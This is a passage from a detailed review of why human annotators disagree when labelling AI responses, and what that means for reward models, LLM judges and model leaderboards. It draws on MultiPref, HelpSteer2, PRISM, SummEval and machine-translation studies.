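Annotators disagreed about refusals far more often in MultiPref, probably because some of its prompts came from Anthropic's harmlessness data, where people had tried to provoke bad behaviour. The mix of causes therefore depends on which prompts a dataset contains.

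### How much of the disagreement is taste?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from annotators' individual preferences rather than their errors. They report that factors such as verbosity, complexity and the interpretation of vague prompts influenced over 75% of disagreements. Their examples make this conclusion believable, but their evidence does not fully support it.

Annotators can disagree about a pair for more than one reason. The percentages add up to about 160% in each dataset, so the average pair has about 1.6 causes. If the longer of two responses also contains a mistake, we cannot tell from the study which difference decided the annotators' choices, so it is safer to say that style influenced a disagreement than that style caused it.

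The researchers inferred the causes themselves from the text, and did not always agree. When only identical sets of causes counted as agreement, their kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. With partial credit for overlapping sets, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 and 0.62. The sample is also small. Even if the frequencies come from all 150 pairs per dataset, the 38% for verbosity has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

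A bigger problem is that they only examined pairs on which annotators disagreed. Many pairs on which annotators agree must also differ noticeably in length. If 40% of those pairs do, finding the same difference in 40% of the disputed pairs would not suggest that length causes disagreement. They could have tested this by labelling a sample of agreed pairs in the same way.

The list also has no category for disagreements caused by an annotator skimming a response or clicking the wrong button. Its "errors" are mistakes in the responses, and the text doesn't show whether an annotator slipped. Someone looking for a cause will nearly always find some difference in style to explain the disagreement. The researchers also required at least one significant preference, which excluded mild splits, where guesses are probably most common.

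Some pairs could reasonably go in a different class. One MultiPref prompt contained "three times nine minus seven" in scrambled spelling. One response said the expression was impossible to evaluate, and the other offered an interpretation. The researchers classified this pair under capabilities, a type of refusal, but the expression equals 20, so calling it impossible could equally count as an error. In a HelpSteer2 pair about finding a generator in modular arithmetic, one response recommended Pollard's rho algorithm and the other the Sieve of Eratosthenes. Neither algorithm finds a generator, so a preference for one over the other is weak evidence about taste or accuracy.

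Wang, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Diffusion Reward Models* that annotators' scores in the same datasets often form separate clusters instead of scattering slightly around an average. For example, 24.3% of HelpSteer2 responses received both low and high scores for helpfulness. Small errors of judgement would rarely produce such a split, but an occasional careless score could.

Annotators took opposite sides on 45.6% of MultiPref pairs, which could reflect real differences in preference or just mistakes. If four annotators each picked the wrong response 14% of the time, independently of each other, they would take opposite sides about as often. But their harmlessness labels were fully consistent on 87.1% of pairs. That could mean the annotators were careful and differed mainly on subjective questions, or just that most pairs contained two harmless responses.

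Differences in taste and unclear requests almost certainly explain a good part of strong disagreements, especially about length and format. Nobody has shown that they explain most disagreement of every kind. To show this, researchers would need to ask annotators for their reasons and repeat some questions later.

### The same responses in two formats

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested whether disagreement comes from the responses or from the way researchers ask about them. Their 33 annotators, recruited from a graduate computer science course, labelled 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. In one format, annotators scored each response separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better response or "none", and recorded how much better the preferred one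 was. The same two people labelled each pair in both formats, at different times and in a different order. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

The researchers turned the separate scores into preferences by checking which response had scored higher. Their published rates give the following breakdown, in which "same choice" includes pairs that both labels called a tie:

| Labels compared | Same choice | One tie, one preference | Opposite choices |
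|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, separate scores | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Two people, direct comparison | 59% | 22% | 19% |
| One person, across the two formats | 60% | 28% | 12% |

Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that direct comparisons are more reliable than scores, although many developers collect comparisons because they expect them to be. Annotators who compared responses directly made identical choices slightly more often, but they also made opposite choices more often. Weighted kappa was almost the same (0.40 for comparisons and 0.38 for preferences derived from scores).

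The last row of the table suggests that stable taste may not explain most disagreement. A single person contradicted their own earlier choice on 12% of pairs when the format changed, while two different people contradicted each other on 14% to 19%. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the formats measure related but different things. Inconsistency within each annotator would produce similar results, and the study cannot separate the two explanations because nobody repeated a format.

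They also checked whether the same items were ambiguous in both formats. They called an item ambiguous if its two annotators differed by at least three points, which happened for 9.8% of separate scores and 13% of comparisons. The two sets of ambiguous items had an overlap of only 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no shared items and 1 means identical sets. Two unrelated sets of roughly this size would overlap by 0.1 to 0.2, so very few items were ambiguous in both formats.

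The two definitions of ambiguity partly pick out different kinds of disagreement, which would lower the overlap even if everyone's taste were stable. For example, a strict annotator might give both responses a 2 and a lenient one might give both a 5. They would disagree on the scores but agree that neither response was better. The low overlap therefore does not mean that the responses hardly matter.

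### How reward models treat divided pairs

A reward model trained on majority labels has no direct information about how close each vote was. When annotators barely agree, a different panel may produce a different majority. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a study of creative writing, calls the majority in such cases a "fragile artifact" of the particular annotators.

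Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset, starting from a Llama 3 model released in 2024. On pairs held back from training, they recorded the probability each model gave to the response it favoured. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on MultiPref's majority labels was at least as confident when annotators were deeply split as when they agreed. Its probability averaged 0.786 on pairs where no annotator had rejected the majority's choice, 0.798 on diverging pairs, and 0.820 on pairs where some annotators significantly preferred each response.

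Training on every individual label lowered the model's average confidence to 0.669 on agreed pairs and 0.663 on diverging ones, so the two were still nearly equal. On HelpSteer2, the model trained on majority labels was only slightly more confident on agreed pairs (0.751) than on diverging pairs (0.722), though the difference was in the expected direction.

LLM judges behaved similarly. On MultiPref, a judge declared a winner on 73.8% of pairs where annotators diverged and 73.1% of pairs where they agreed. On HelpSteer2, the rates were 57.3% and 64.6%. Declaring a winner when annotators diverge can penalise a model for a consistent policy that some users would want. For instance, a model can reasonably handle a vague prompt by covering several interpretations or by asking the user what they meant, but a judge gave the first kind of response an average of 8.48 out of 10 and the second 6.94.

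### Predicting how people will differ

An ordinary reward model can represent uncertainty about a pair only by giving the two responses closer scores, which is also how it represents two equally good responses. Zhang and colleagues proposed a distributional reward model, which predicts a range of rewards for each response. Their main version predicts a mean, which represents how much people like the response on average, and a variance, which represents how much their opinions differ.

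During training, the model's predicted difference between two responses' rewards is converted into a label. A difference of less than 0.5 either way counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and 1.5 or more as a significant one. The model learns to match the share of annotators who gave each label. If it predicts that response A's reward is one point higher on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the difference, then it predicts that 84% of people will prefer A, 16% will call a tie and almost nobody will prefer B. With a standard deviation of 2, it predicts 60% for A, 17% for a tie and 23% for B.

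The researchers used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well each model identified diverging pairs. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen diverging pair as more contested than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

On MultiPref, the ordinary model trained on majority labels had an AUROC of 0.458, and the distributional model had 0.615. Accuracy at predicting which response annotators preferred stayed at about 66%. On HelpSteer2, a version that predicts the share of annotators giving each score from 1 to 5 raised AUROC from 0.482 to 0.648, but accuracy fell from 68.3% to 65.9%. The 0.16 gain on MultiPref sounds larger than it is because the ordinary model did slightly worse than guessing. With an AUROC of 0.615, the new model still gets almost four in ten of these comparisons wrong.

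*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that choices alone cannot determine both the mean and the variance, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The fixed cutoffs that Zhang and colleagues used avoid this problem, but only because their annotators recorded how strong each preference was.

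Fang and colleagues instead add two rough judgements of whether each response's quality passes a low bar and a high bar. With a small Llama model trained on MultiPref, accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark was 71.7% for Bradley–Terry, 73.2% for a plain mean-and-variance model and 80.4% for a version with the extra judgements. But those judgements came from a newer language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the improvement may partly reflect that model's ability to judge quality. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the same version scored 58.2%, slightly below Bradley–Terry's 59.3%.

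A normal distribution has a single peak, so a mean and a variance also cannot describe a response that half of people love and half hate. The model in *Diffusion Reward Models* draws many possible rewards for each response, and these can form several groups. The rewards formed several groups for 55.5% of HelpSteer2 responses whose human helpfulness scores differed by at least two points, but also for 37.6% of responses whose scores differed by at most one.

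## Would the same person give the same answer again?

Predicting how people's opinions will split only makes sense if each person's label reflects a lasting opinion. Researchers can check this by measuring test-retest consistency, which is how often someone makes the same choice when shown the same pair of responses again with their first answer hidden.

Asking each person twice measures how consistent their own choices are, which agreement between people can't do. In the earlier example, two people agreed 62.5% of the time both when 75% of people always preferred one response and when everyone picked it 75% of the time. If asked again, people would repeat every choice in the first case but only 62.5% of their choices in the second.

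People should generally agree with their own earlier answers at least as often as they agree with each other. If each person has some fixed chance of choosing A, the gap between the two agreement rates is twice the variance of that chance across people. A large gap therefore means that people differ in lasting ways, but it doesn't show who is right, since someone can make the same mistake twice. The timing of the second session also matters, because people may remember their first answer after a few minutes and may have changed their minds after a year.

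### The same comparisons three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is about chatbots that remember their users. Its participants compared pairs of responses to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. The same model wrote both responses in a pair, but it had notes about the participant for only one. Participants could call either response much better or slightly better, or call the two about the same. Ten participants judged 75 of these pairs again after three days.

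They preferred the same response both times in 51 of the 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had first called a response slightly better and 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had called it much better. The overall rate has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and the difference between slight and strong preferences could be due to chance.

The other 32% included ties as well as reversals. All 75 first answers favoured one response, but in the second session people could also answer "about the same". If they chose ties at the same rate as in the full dataset, 18%, only about 14% of the comparisons were reversals.

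People in this study repeated their own choices about as often as two different people agree in other studies. If most disagreement came from lasting differences in taste, we would expect people to agree with themselves more often than with others. But each participant judged responses to their own questions, so nobody else labelled the same pairs, and the study can't measure the difference between these two rates of agreement.

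Because slight preferences were so inconsistent, the researchers tested their reward model only on the 291 pairs with a strong preference. It predicted 72.8% of these choices, which they describe as approaching the retest rate of 73.9%. A model can score above the retest rate, though. Ignoring ties, someone who picks their usual favourite with probability *q* repeats a choice with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². A retest rate of 73.9% gives a *q* of about 0.85, so a model that always predicted each person's usual favourite would be right about 85% of the time.

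### Steadier answers to a different question

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found much more stable answers in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, a study of how alike different models' responses are. Eight annotators rated the similarity of pairs of responses from 1 (very different) to 5 (nearly identical), first overall and then, a day later, separately for meaning and form. In each round, every annotator saw three pairs twice, with the two responses swapped and at least 12 other items in between.

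| Question | Same rating on repeat | Average change in points | Alpha between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall similarity | 16 of 24 | 0.33 | 0.373 |
| Similarity of meaning | 19 of 24 | 0.21 | 0.329 |
| Similarity of form | 18 of 24 | 0.25 | 0.606 |

No rating changed by more than one point. Ratings of meaning had the lowest agreement between annotators (alpha = 0.329) but were the most often repeated exactly. The annotators seem to have had steady but different ideas of what counts as the same meaning, which could look like guessing from the alpha alone.

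The tasks are too different to show that preferences are less stable than similarity judgments. Qiu and colleagues told annotators not to consider which response was better, defined every point on the scale and gave worked examples. Their annotators also saw the repeated pairs in the same session, when they could still remember some.

The two scales are also scored differently. Moving from 3 to 4 on the similarity scale counts as a small change, but moving from "slightly better" to "about the same" counts as a failure to choose the same side. A person could therefore be equally inconsistent on both scales but look much worse on the preference scale.

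People can also be fairly consistent when a task is more factual. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), one person labelled the topics of news articles twice, and the two sets of labels agreed with an alpha of about 0.80.

### Do some labels express no preference?

In a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should ask whether labels express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They draw on about sixty years of research into surveys and decisions to describe four kinds of answer people give.

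A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view on the question. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated on several issues. Many seemed to have answered at random. Jon Krosnick later argued that people without an opinion answer anyway to cooperate or avoid looking ignorant. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can greatly change its results.

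A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations stand out at the time. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in 1971 that people may choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Research on framing, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman pioneered, found that people react differently to a 90% survival rate than to a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing. John Zaller proposed that people hold a mixture of considerations about a political topic and answer from the ones that come to mind.

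Constructed preferences still carry some information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that a developer can reasonably train on it. They worry that a single label looks the same whether it comes from a weak preference, no preference or a reaction to the wording.

A measurement artefact comes from the task, for example when someone misreads a response, misunderstands the scale or understands the question differently from other people. Psychologists look for differences in interpretation by testing whether a question works the same way across groups, a property they call measurement invariance. A repeat test can't detect these differences, because someone can interpret "helpful" in the same unusual way every time.

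On this account, genuine preferences stay the same over time and when the question is reworded. They also predict what people do and fit their related views. Some genuine preferences are not yet settled, so they can vary a little.

### Looking for contradictions in existing data

Few preference datasets include deliberate repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for near-repeats in two public datasets. In the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 participants chatted with language models and rated the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers stored as a score from 1 to 100. In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harm from 0 to 100, but did not rate any responses.

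The researchers converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be close for texts with similar meanings, and used the embeddings to pair similar prompts that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, compared with 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM pairs, the prompt, response and model were all identical. The researchers read these and sorted them into their four categories:

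| Category | Cases | Example of one person's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 10, 50 and 100 for a routine reply to "Hello" |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | 47 and 1 for a response that only repeated the user's question |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing that someone who leads an insurrection is not a good person |

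The PluriHarms pairs of ratings came from seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. On the three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent in meaning, a person's two scores differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request in different words.

### How well does the evidence support the argument?

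The 35.7% for PluriHarms is too high as an estimate of inconsistency because it includes four pairs of prompts that the researchers thought differed in harm. In one pair, one prompt asked about gaining the trust of children under 12 online, and the other asked about teenagers. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, people rated the prompt the researchers considered more harmful over 15 points higher in 106 cases. These cases also meet the 15-point definition of inconsistency and make up 44% of the 240 inconsistent pairs.

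Even the three "equivalent" pairs may not be equivalent, since one researcher decided which prompts meant the same thing. The first reactor prompt averaged 79.6 for harm and the second 64.7, perhaps because the first mentioned ignoring alarms and the second mentioned maximising power output. If people generally see one request as worse, a person who scores the two differently may be responding to a real difference.

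The PRISM figure has a similar problem. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses. When the responses differ, a gap of 15 points may just mean that one was better. The paper's appendix gives a much higher rate for PRISM at the same similarity threshold, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs. PRISM participants saw responses from up to four models to each opening prompt, which could produce about 48,000 pairs with the same prompt. If the 43,933 pairs include such pairs, the higher rate mostly shows that people can tell responses apart.

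The 44 exact repeats are better evidence, but the researchers selected them because the scores differed. They don't report how many exact repeats received similar scores, so we can't use the 25 non-attitudes to estimate what share of all labels express no preference, as the researchers acknowledge. They also used the type of content to help categorize cases, so it is not surprising that they classified all 18 greetings and other generic exchanges as non-attitudes. Only four cases involved contested values, the kind of judgment that worries them most.

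Some of the 44 may not be repeats over time. After the opening turn, PRISM shows two responses from the same model side by side, and in a short exchange such as a thank-you these could be identical. Someone who gives very different scores to two identical responses shown together has probably not changed their mind. They may have used the sliders to pick one, or not cared where they put them. That would still support the idea that some ratings express no preference, but it would be little evidence of whether people's preferences last.

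Ratings can also change when preferences do not. Someone who feels stricter one day may score both responses 20 points lower and still prefer the same one. Arena's voters became stricter without changing their idea of which answer was better. But someone who scores two responses 80 and 82 could reverse their choice by moving each score only a few points. The share of ratings that move by 15 points therefore can't be converted into a share of preference labels that would flip. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that sliders demand more thought, which adds some noise to each person's answers.

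In a later study, *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to chat with four models at once, then rate and rank them. The ratings and rankings produced the same favourite 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People gave both answers in the same sitting, so this is not a retest, but it shows that the way a question is asked can change the winner even when the conversations are the same.

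The returning participants seemed much more settled about how AI should behave in general. When the researchers showed them what they had written about this in 2023, 92.0% agreed it still reflected their preferences, although 46.8% edited it when given the chance. Agreeing with your own earlier words is easier than coming up with the same answer again, so the 92.0% probably overstates how stable these views are.

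### Does removing inconsistent annotators change the result?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. They measured inconsistency differently for this analysis. They used three language models to sort the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. They then measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme and divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's scores. A ratio near 1 means the person's scores varied as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts.

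The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether its harm score was above 50, first drawing from everyone and then from only the more consistent half. According to the appendix, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%). Another 11 changed when only the less consistent half voted. That makes 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine the two results.

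A consistent person can also have a high ratio. Li and colleagues wrote their prompts to vary in harm and included many borderline cases, so a person who carefully separates mild from serious prompts about self-harm will have more varied scores than a person who rates them all as very harmful. The less consistent half also gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average. Removing them leaves a stricter panel, which would change some verdicts even if both halves were equally reliable.

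### Replies to the argument

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that statistical models can estimate how reliable each annotator is, but give two reasons why such models may not solve the problem. First, they argue that the four kinds of answer need different treatment. A developer should discard or give less weight to a non-attitude, but should fix the question when it produces an artefact. Second, they argue that inconsistency pushes harm ratings in one direction, which ordinary noise models handle poorly. The first reason is persuasive, but the second depends on the within-theme measure, which may count leniency or careful distinctions as inconsistency.

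The researchers argue that averaging over many labels removes random inconsistencies but not a shared reaction to wording. This is right in principle, and it matters for ratings of single prompts. It matters less when people compare two responses to the same prompt, because both responses share the prompt's wording. A shared reaction to the wording of the responses themselves would remain.

A simpler explanation is that annotators were inattentive. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that people who pass attention checks are also inconsistent, and that inconsistency varies with the content and wording. They also found that traits such as age, education and political views predicted almost none of the differences in inconsistency. But someone can pass an attention check and still give little attention to a greeting because they have no preference about it. The researchers acknowledge that they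 can't observe what people were thinking and that different causes can produce the same scores.

They do not show how common these problems are. Nobody has yet shown that filtering or reweighting labels would improve a reward model, and a filter that removes people with unusual but stable views could make the model worse.

Collecting repeats from the start would answer some of these questions at little cost. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in another session. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. With 20 repeats, a measured consistency of 75% has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, which is precise enough to identify someone who answers almost at random, but not to rank careful annotators. Across the whole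 panel, 500 repeats would reduce the margin to about four points.

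## Does the result depend on who is asked?

Someone who always makes the same choice when asked again may still choose differently from people with other training, tastes or backgrounds. Developers therefore have to decide whose labels to collect, often choosing between crowdworkers, who are cheap and easy to recruit, and experts, who may notice mistakes that other readers miss. The two groups often disagree about individual pairs of responses. Whether this changes a ranking of models depends on how closely matched the models are and whether the disagreements favour some models over others.

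### Experts and crowdworkers on the same pairs

In *Whose Gold?* (August 2026), the independent researcher Anik Jha compared experts with crowdworkers using MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts and two crowdworkers labelled every pair of responses. The experts had a graduate degree in a relevant subject, according to *ResponseRank*. The two experts disagreed on half the pairs, which left no expert majority on those pairs. Jha therefore concentrated on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers also agreed with each other.

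The experts' label differed from the crowdworkers' label on 23.6% of these pairs. The panels chose opposite winners on 9.2%, and one panel called a tie on the other 14.4%. Using all 10,461 pairs requires a rule for split panels, and the rate of opposite winners depends heavily on that rule. The rate was 2.5% if a split counted as a tie, but 29.8% if a split went to response A whenever either annotator had chosen it.

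Jha repeated the test on MT-Bench, where the benchmark's authors and recruited experts had both labelled some of the same comparisons. On the 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the two groups' labels differed 30.5% of the time, and they chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time. Both groups were specialists, so this test provides no evidence about crowdworkers.

These rates do not show how much of the disagreement comes from expertise, because two panels from the same population would also contradict each other sometimes. For example, if four similar annotators each have an 18% chance of picking the less popular response and there are no ties, two panels of two will choose opposite winners on about 9% of the pairs where each panel is unanimous. Jha does not report such a baseline. One way to get it would be to form two mixed panels, each with one expert and one crowdworker, and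 check whether they contradict each other less often than the experts and crowdworkers do.

### Why the rankings stayed the same

Both panels ranked MultiPref's six models in the same order, and so did both groups on MT-Bench's six models. Rankings can match even when groups disagree on individual comparisons, because a model's win rate depends only on the difference between the number of changes that help it and the number that hurt it. Suppose experts prefer a model's responses in 600 of 1,000 comparisons, and crowdworkers choose the opposite winner in 92 of the 1,000. If 46 of those changes help the model and 46 hurt it, its win rate stays at 60%. If 22 help and 70 hurt, it falls to 55.2%.

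Random reversals would lower the win rate slightly, to about 58.2%, because a model with 600 wins has more wins than losses to reverse. But they would pull every model towards 50% in the same proportion, so a model that started at 55% would end up at about 54.1% and still be behind. Rankings change when one panel systematically likes a model more than the other panel does, or when two models are so close that a small imbalance can swap them.

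On MultiPref, replacing the experts with crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points (standard deviation 1.9). Some of this is chance. If the models appeared equally often, each was in about 3,500 comparisons, and random differences between the panels would typically move a win rate by about one point. The spread was larger than that, which suggests that the panels favoured somewhat different models.

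Two neighbouring models swap places if the change of panel moves one relative to the other by more than the gap between them. Jha estimates that these relative shifts have a standard deviation of 2.6 points. If they follow a normal distribution, the chance of a swap is:

chance of a swap = 1 − Φ(gap / 2.6)

Here Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. The gaps between neighbouring models on MultiPref were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. The two models 0.8 points apart had a 38% chance of swapping places, while the two 11.1 points apart had almost no chance.

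Jha then estimated how often a change of panel would alter larger leaderboards:

| Models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that at least one model moves |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 0.9997 |

The calculation spreads the models evenly over the same range of win rates as the original six, about 20 points, and assumes that a new panel would shift each model's win rate independently and by the same typical amount as on MultiPref. That amount comes from only six models in one dataset, so it could be quite different for other models or datasets.

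Jha extrapolates because a second method, which resampled MultiPref's pairs and checked how often the two panels' rankings differed, also gave 0.28 for six models. The match is weak support, because the calculation gives 0.28 only if neighbouring models are all 4 points apart, and four of the five real gaps are under 3 points. With the real gaps, it gives about 0.6. The resampling also reuses the same annotators' labels, so it can't show how a new panel would rank the models.

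The 0.86, if it is right, is the chance that the ranking changes in any way. On the same assumptions, only about 2 of the 45 pairs on a ten-model leaderboard would change order. Such changes matter most when the leading models are close together. The top ten on Arena in September 2026 were only about two points apart in expected win rate, which is less than the typical relative shift between two models on MultiPref.

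### When the panel decides the winner

Differences between panels do not cancel out when one panel consistently objects to something the other accepts. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 readers from creative writing master's programmes and 516 college-educated general readers to compare short literary excerpts. Each pair had one excerpt by a trained writer and one by an AI model, both imitating the same famous author, and readers did not know which was which.

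When the models worked from a prompt alone, the trained readers preferred the human writing and the general readers preferred the AI's. Based on the published odds ratios for writing quality (0.13 and 1.82), the trained readers chose the AI's excerpt about 27% of the time and the general readers about 57%. General readers didn't mark down excerpts that an AI detector had flagged, but trained readers were much less likely to choose them, partly because those excerpts contained more clichés.

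The general readers hardly agreed about individual excerpts (kappa of 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained readers), but there were so many of them that a slight shared preference produced a clear result. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports majority labels from a similar comparison, where the split was even wider. Experts preferred the human writing 82.7% of the time and general readers 44.0%.

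Chakrabarty and colleagues then trained one of the models on each author's complete works. After this training, both groups preferred the AI's writing, though the trained readers did so less often (58% of the time, compared with 70% for the general readers). The models date from 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current AI writing. The trained readers had also written the human excerpts, and although nobody judged their own, they may have favored each other's style.

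### Two reliable panels with unrelated scores

A panel can also give consistent scores that don't identify the better system. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) had 16 systems' summaries of the same 100 news articles scored, 1,600 summaries in all. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Two of the experts had written academic papers on automatic summarisation, and the third had written an undergraduate thesis on it. The correlation between the experts' average scores and the crowdworkers' was close to zero.

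For example, one summary of a story about a royal guard who slipped on a manhole cover contained the words "caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency, since its facts were right. The crowdworkers gave it 2.8 for fluency and 3.2 for consistency.

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used these scores to test an LLM judge. The judge, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, scored every summary on the same four qualities. Its scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' averages but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. A developer could therefore report that the judge agrees with people well or hardly at all, depending on which panel they chose.

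A better judge would probably not predict the crowdworkers' scores more accurately. The average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest model Narayanan tested to 0.55 for the largest, which is 64 times as large, but the correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.05. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the judge did.

The crowdworkers were not guessing either. One crowdworker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. The reliability of the five-person average was 0.82 to 0.83, compared with 0.71 to 0.96 for the three experts, so both panels would have passed a check of reliability alone.

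Narayanan found the problem by measuring what the scores varied with. Suppose systems X and Y each summarise two articles. If the crowdworkers give both summaries of the first article a 4 and both summaries of the second a 2, they may agree perfectly, but X and Y each average 3. The scores vary with the article and not the system, so they can't rank the systems. If the experts give X a 4 both times and Y a 2 both times, their scores vary only with the system.

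Eta squared is the share of the variation in scores that lies between groups. Random scores would give an eta squared of about 0.009 when grouped by the 16 systems and about 0.062 when grouped by the 100 articles.

| Panel | Share between systems | Share between articles |
|---|---|---|
| Three experts | 0.18–0.34 | 0.05–0.23 |
| Five crowdworkers | 0.006–0.012 | 0.11–0.16 |
| Expected from random scores | 0.009 | 0.062 |

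The crowdworkers' scores were no better than random at separating the systems, although some systems were clearly worse than others. The experts' average ratings for factual consistency ranged from 3.27 for the weakest system to 4.99 for the strongest.

Expertise may not explain the gap, because the two panels followed different procedures. Both had the same instructions, but in a second round the experts rechecked scores that were far from another expert's and could see the scores the others had given. This raised their Krippendorff's alpha from 0.41, which was below the crowdworkers' 0.49, to 0.71. The second round probably explains much of the experts' high agreement with each other. It is less likely to explain their agreement with the judge, which was not given their scores.

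The two panels may also have understood the four qualities differently. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports a similar problem with ratings of empathy in conversations, where crowdworkers agreed poorly with experts (median weighted kappa of 0.33). The proposed explanation is that crowdworkers gave speakers credit for good intentions, while the experts applied formal definitions.

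Narayanan does not identify the cause on SummEval, and a difference in standards does not easily explain the pattern. Over 80% of the variation in the crowdworkers' average scores was consistent between workers, but articles and systems together account for less than a fifth of it. The five workers therefore agreed about something specific to each summary that was almost unrelated to its length, the system that wrote it or the experts' opinion. This could happen if someone had mistakenly attached each set of five scores to a different summary of the same article. There is no direct evidence of such an error, but one of Narayanan's checks, reproducing the published alphas, could not have detected it, because alpha stays the same when all five scores move together.

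### An earlier case in translation

Researchers in machine translation had already found that different panels can produce different rankings. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers and professional translators rate the same translations from the 2020 edition of WMT, an annual translation competition, on the same scale from 0 to 6. Each of the two language pairs had ten sets of translations, some by people and the rest by machines.

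For Chinese to English, the professionals ranked both human translations above all eight machine systems. The crowdworkers ranked one human translation second and the other seventh, and their top choice was a machine system that the professionals ranked seventh. In the published rankings, the two groups put 17 of the 45 possible pairs in opposite orders. For English to German, they differed on only 3 of the 45 pairs.

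The spread of the scores helps explain why the results differ between the two language pairs. The crowdworkers' average scores for Chinese to English all fell between 4.83 and 5.11, so tiny changes could reorder them. For English to German they ranged from 4.85 to 5.31, and the professionals' scores were much further apart, from 3.32 to 5.16. The crowdworkers' averages were probably also noisier, because only one crowdworker rated each segment, compared with three professionals.

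Noise does not fully explain the difference between crowdworkers and professionals. One of the German translations was a deliberately free paraphrase by a linguist. Professionals ranked it above every machine system, but crowdworkers ranked two machine systems above it. Freitag and colleagues think crowdworkers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check. A second group of professionals, who marked each error instead of giving an overall rating, ranked the translations almost exactly as the first group had.

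### Which panel do LLM judges agree with?

The judge on SummEval agreed much more with the experts than with the crowdworkers, but judges on MultiPref agreed slightly more with the crowdworkers. Jha tested two Qwen models and one of Google's Gemma models, showing each pair of responses in both orders. On pairs where a judge gave the same answer in both orders, it matched the crowdworkers' majority label 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than the experts'. Jha's main analysis, planned in advance, included every pair and found smaller differences of 2.2 to 4.3 points. For two of the three judges, the confidence interval for that difference included zero.

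The results conflict less than they seem to. On SummEval, the crowdworkers' scores were unrelated to nearly everything Narayanan measured, so any judge that could recognise a good summary would agree more with the experts. MultiPref's crowdworkers and experts mostly agreed with each other when each panel was unanimous, so a judge's agreement with the two panels could differ much less than on SummEval.

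The tasks also differed. Narayanan gave the judge a definition of each quality to apply, which is closer to what the experts did. MultiPref's labels record an overall preference, which has no such definition. The experts also knew different things. Knowing how to evaluate summaries helps with judging any summary, while a degree in biology helps mainly with spotting errors about biology, which both a judge and the crowdworkers may miss.

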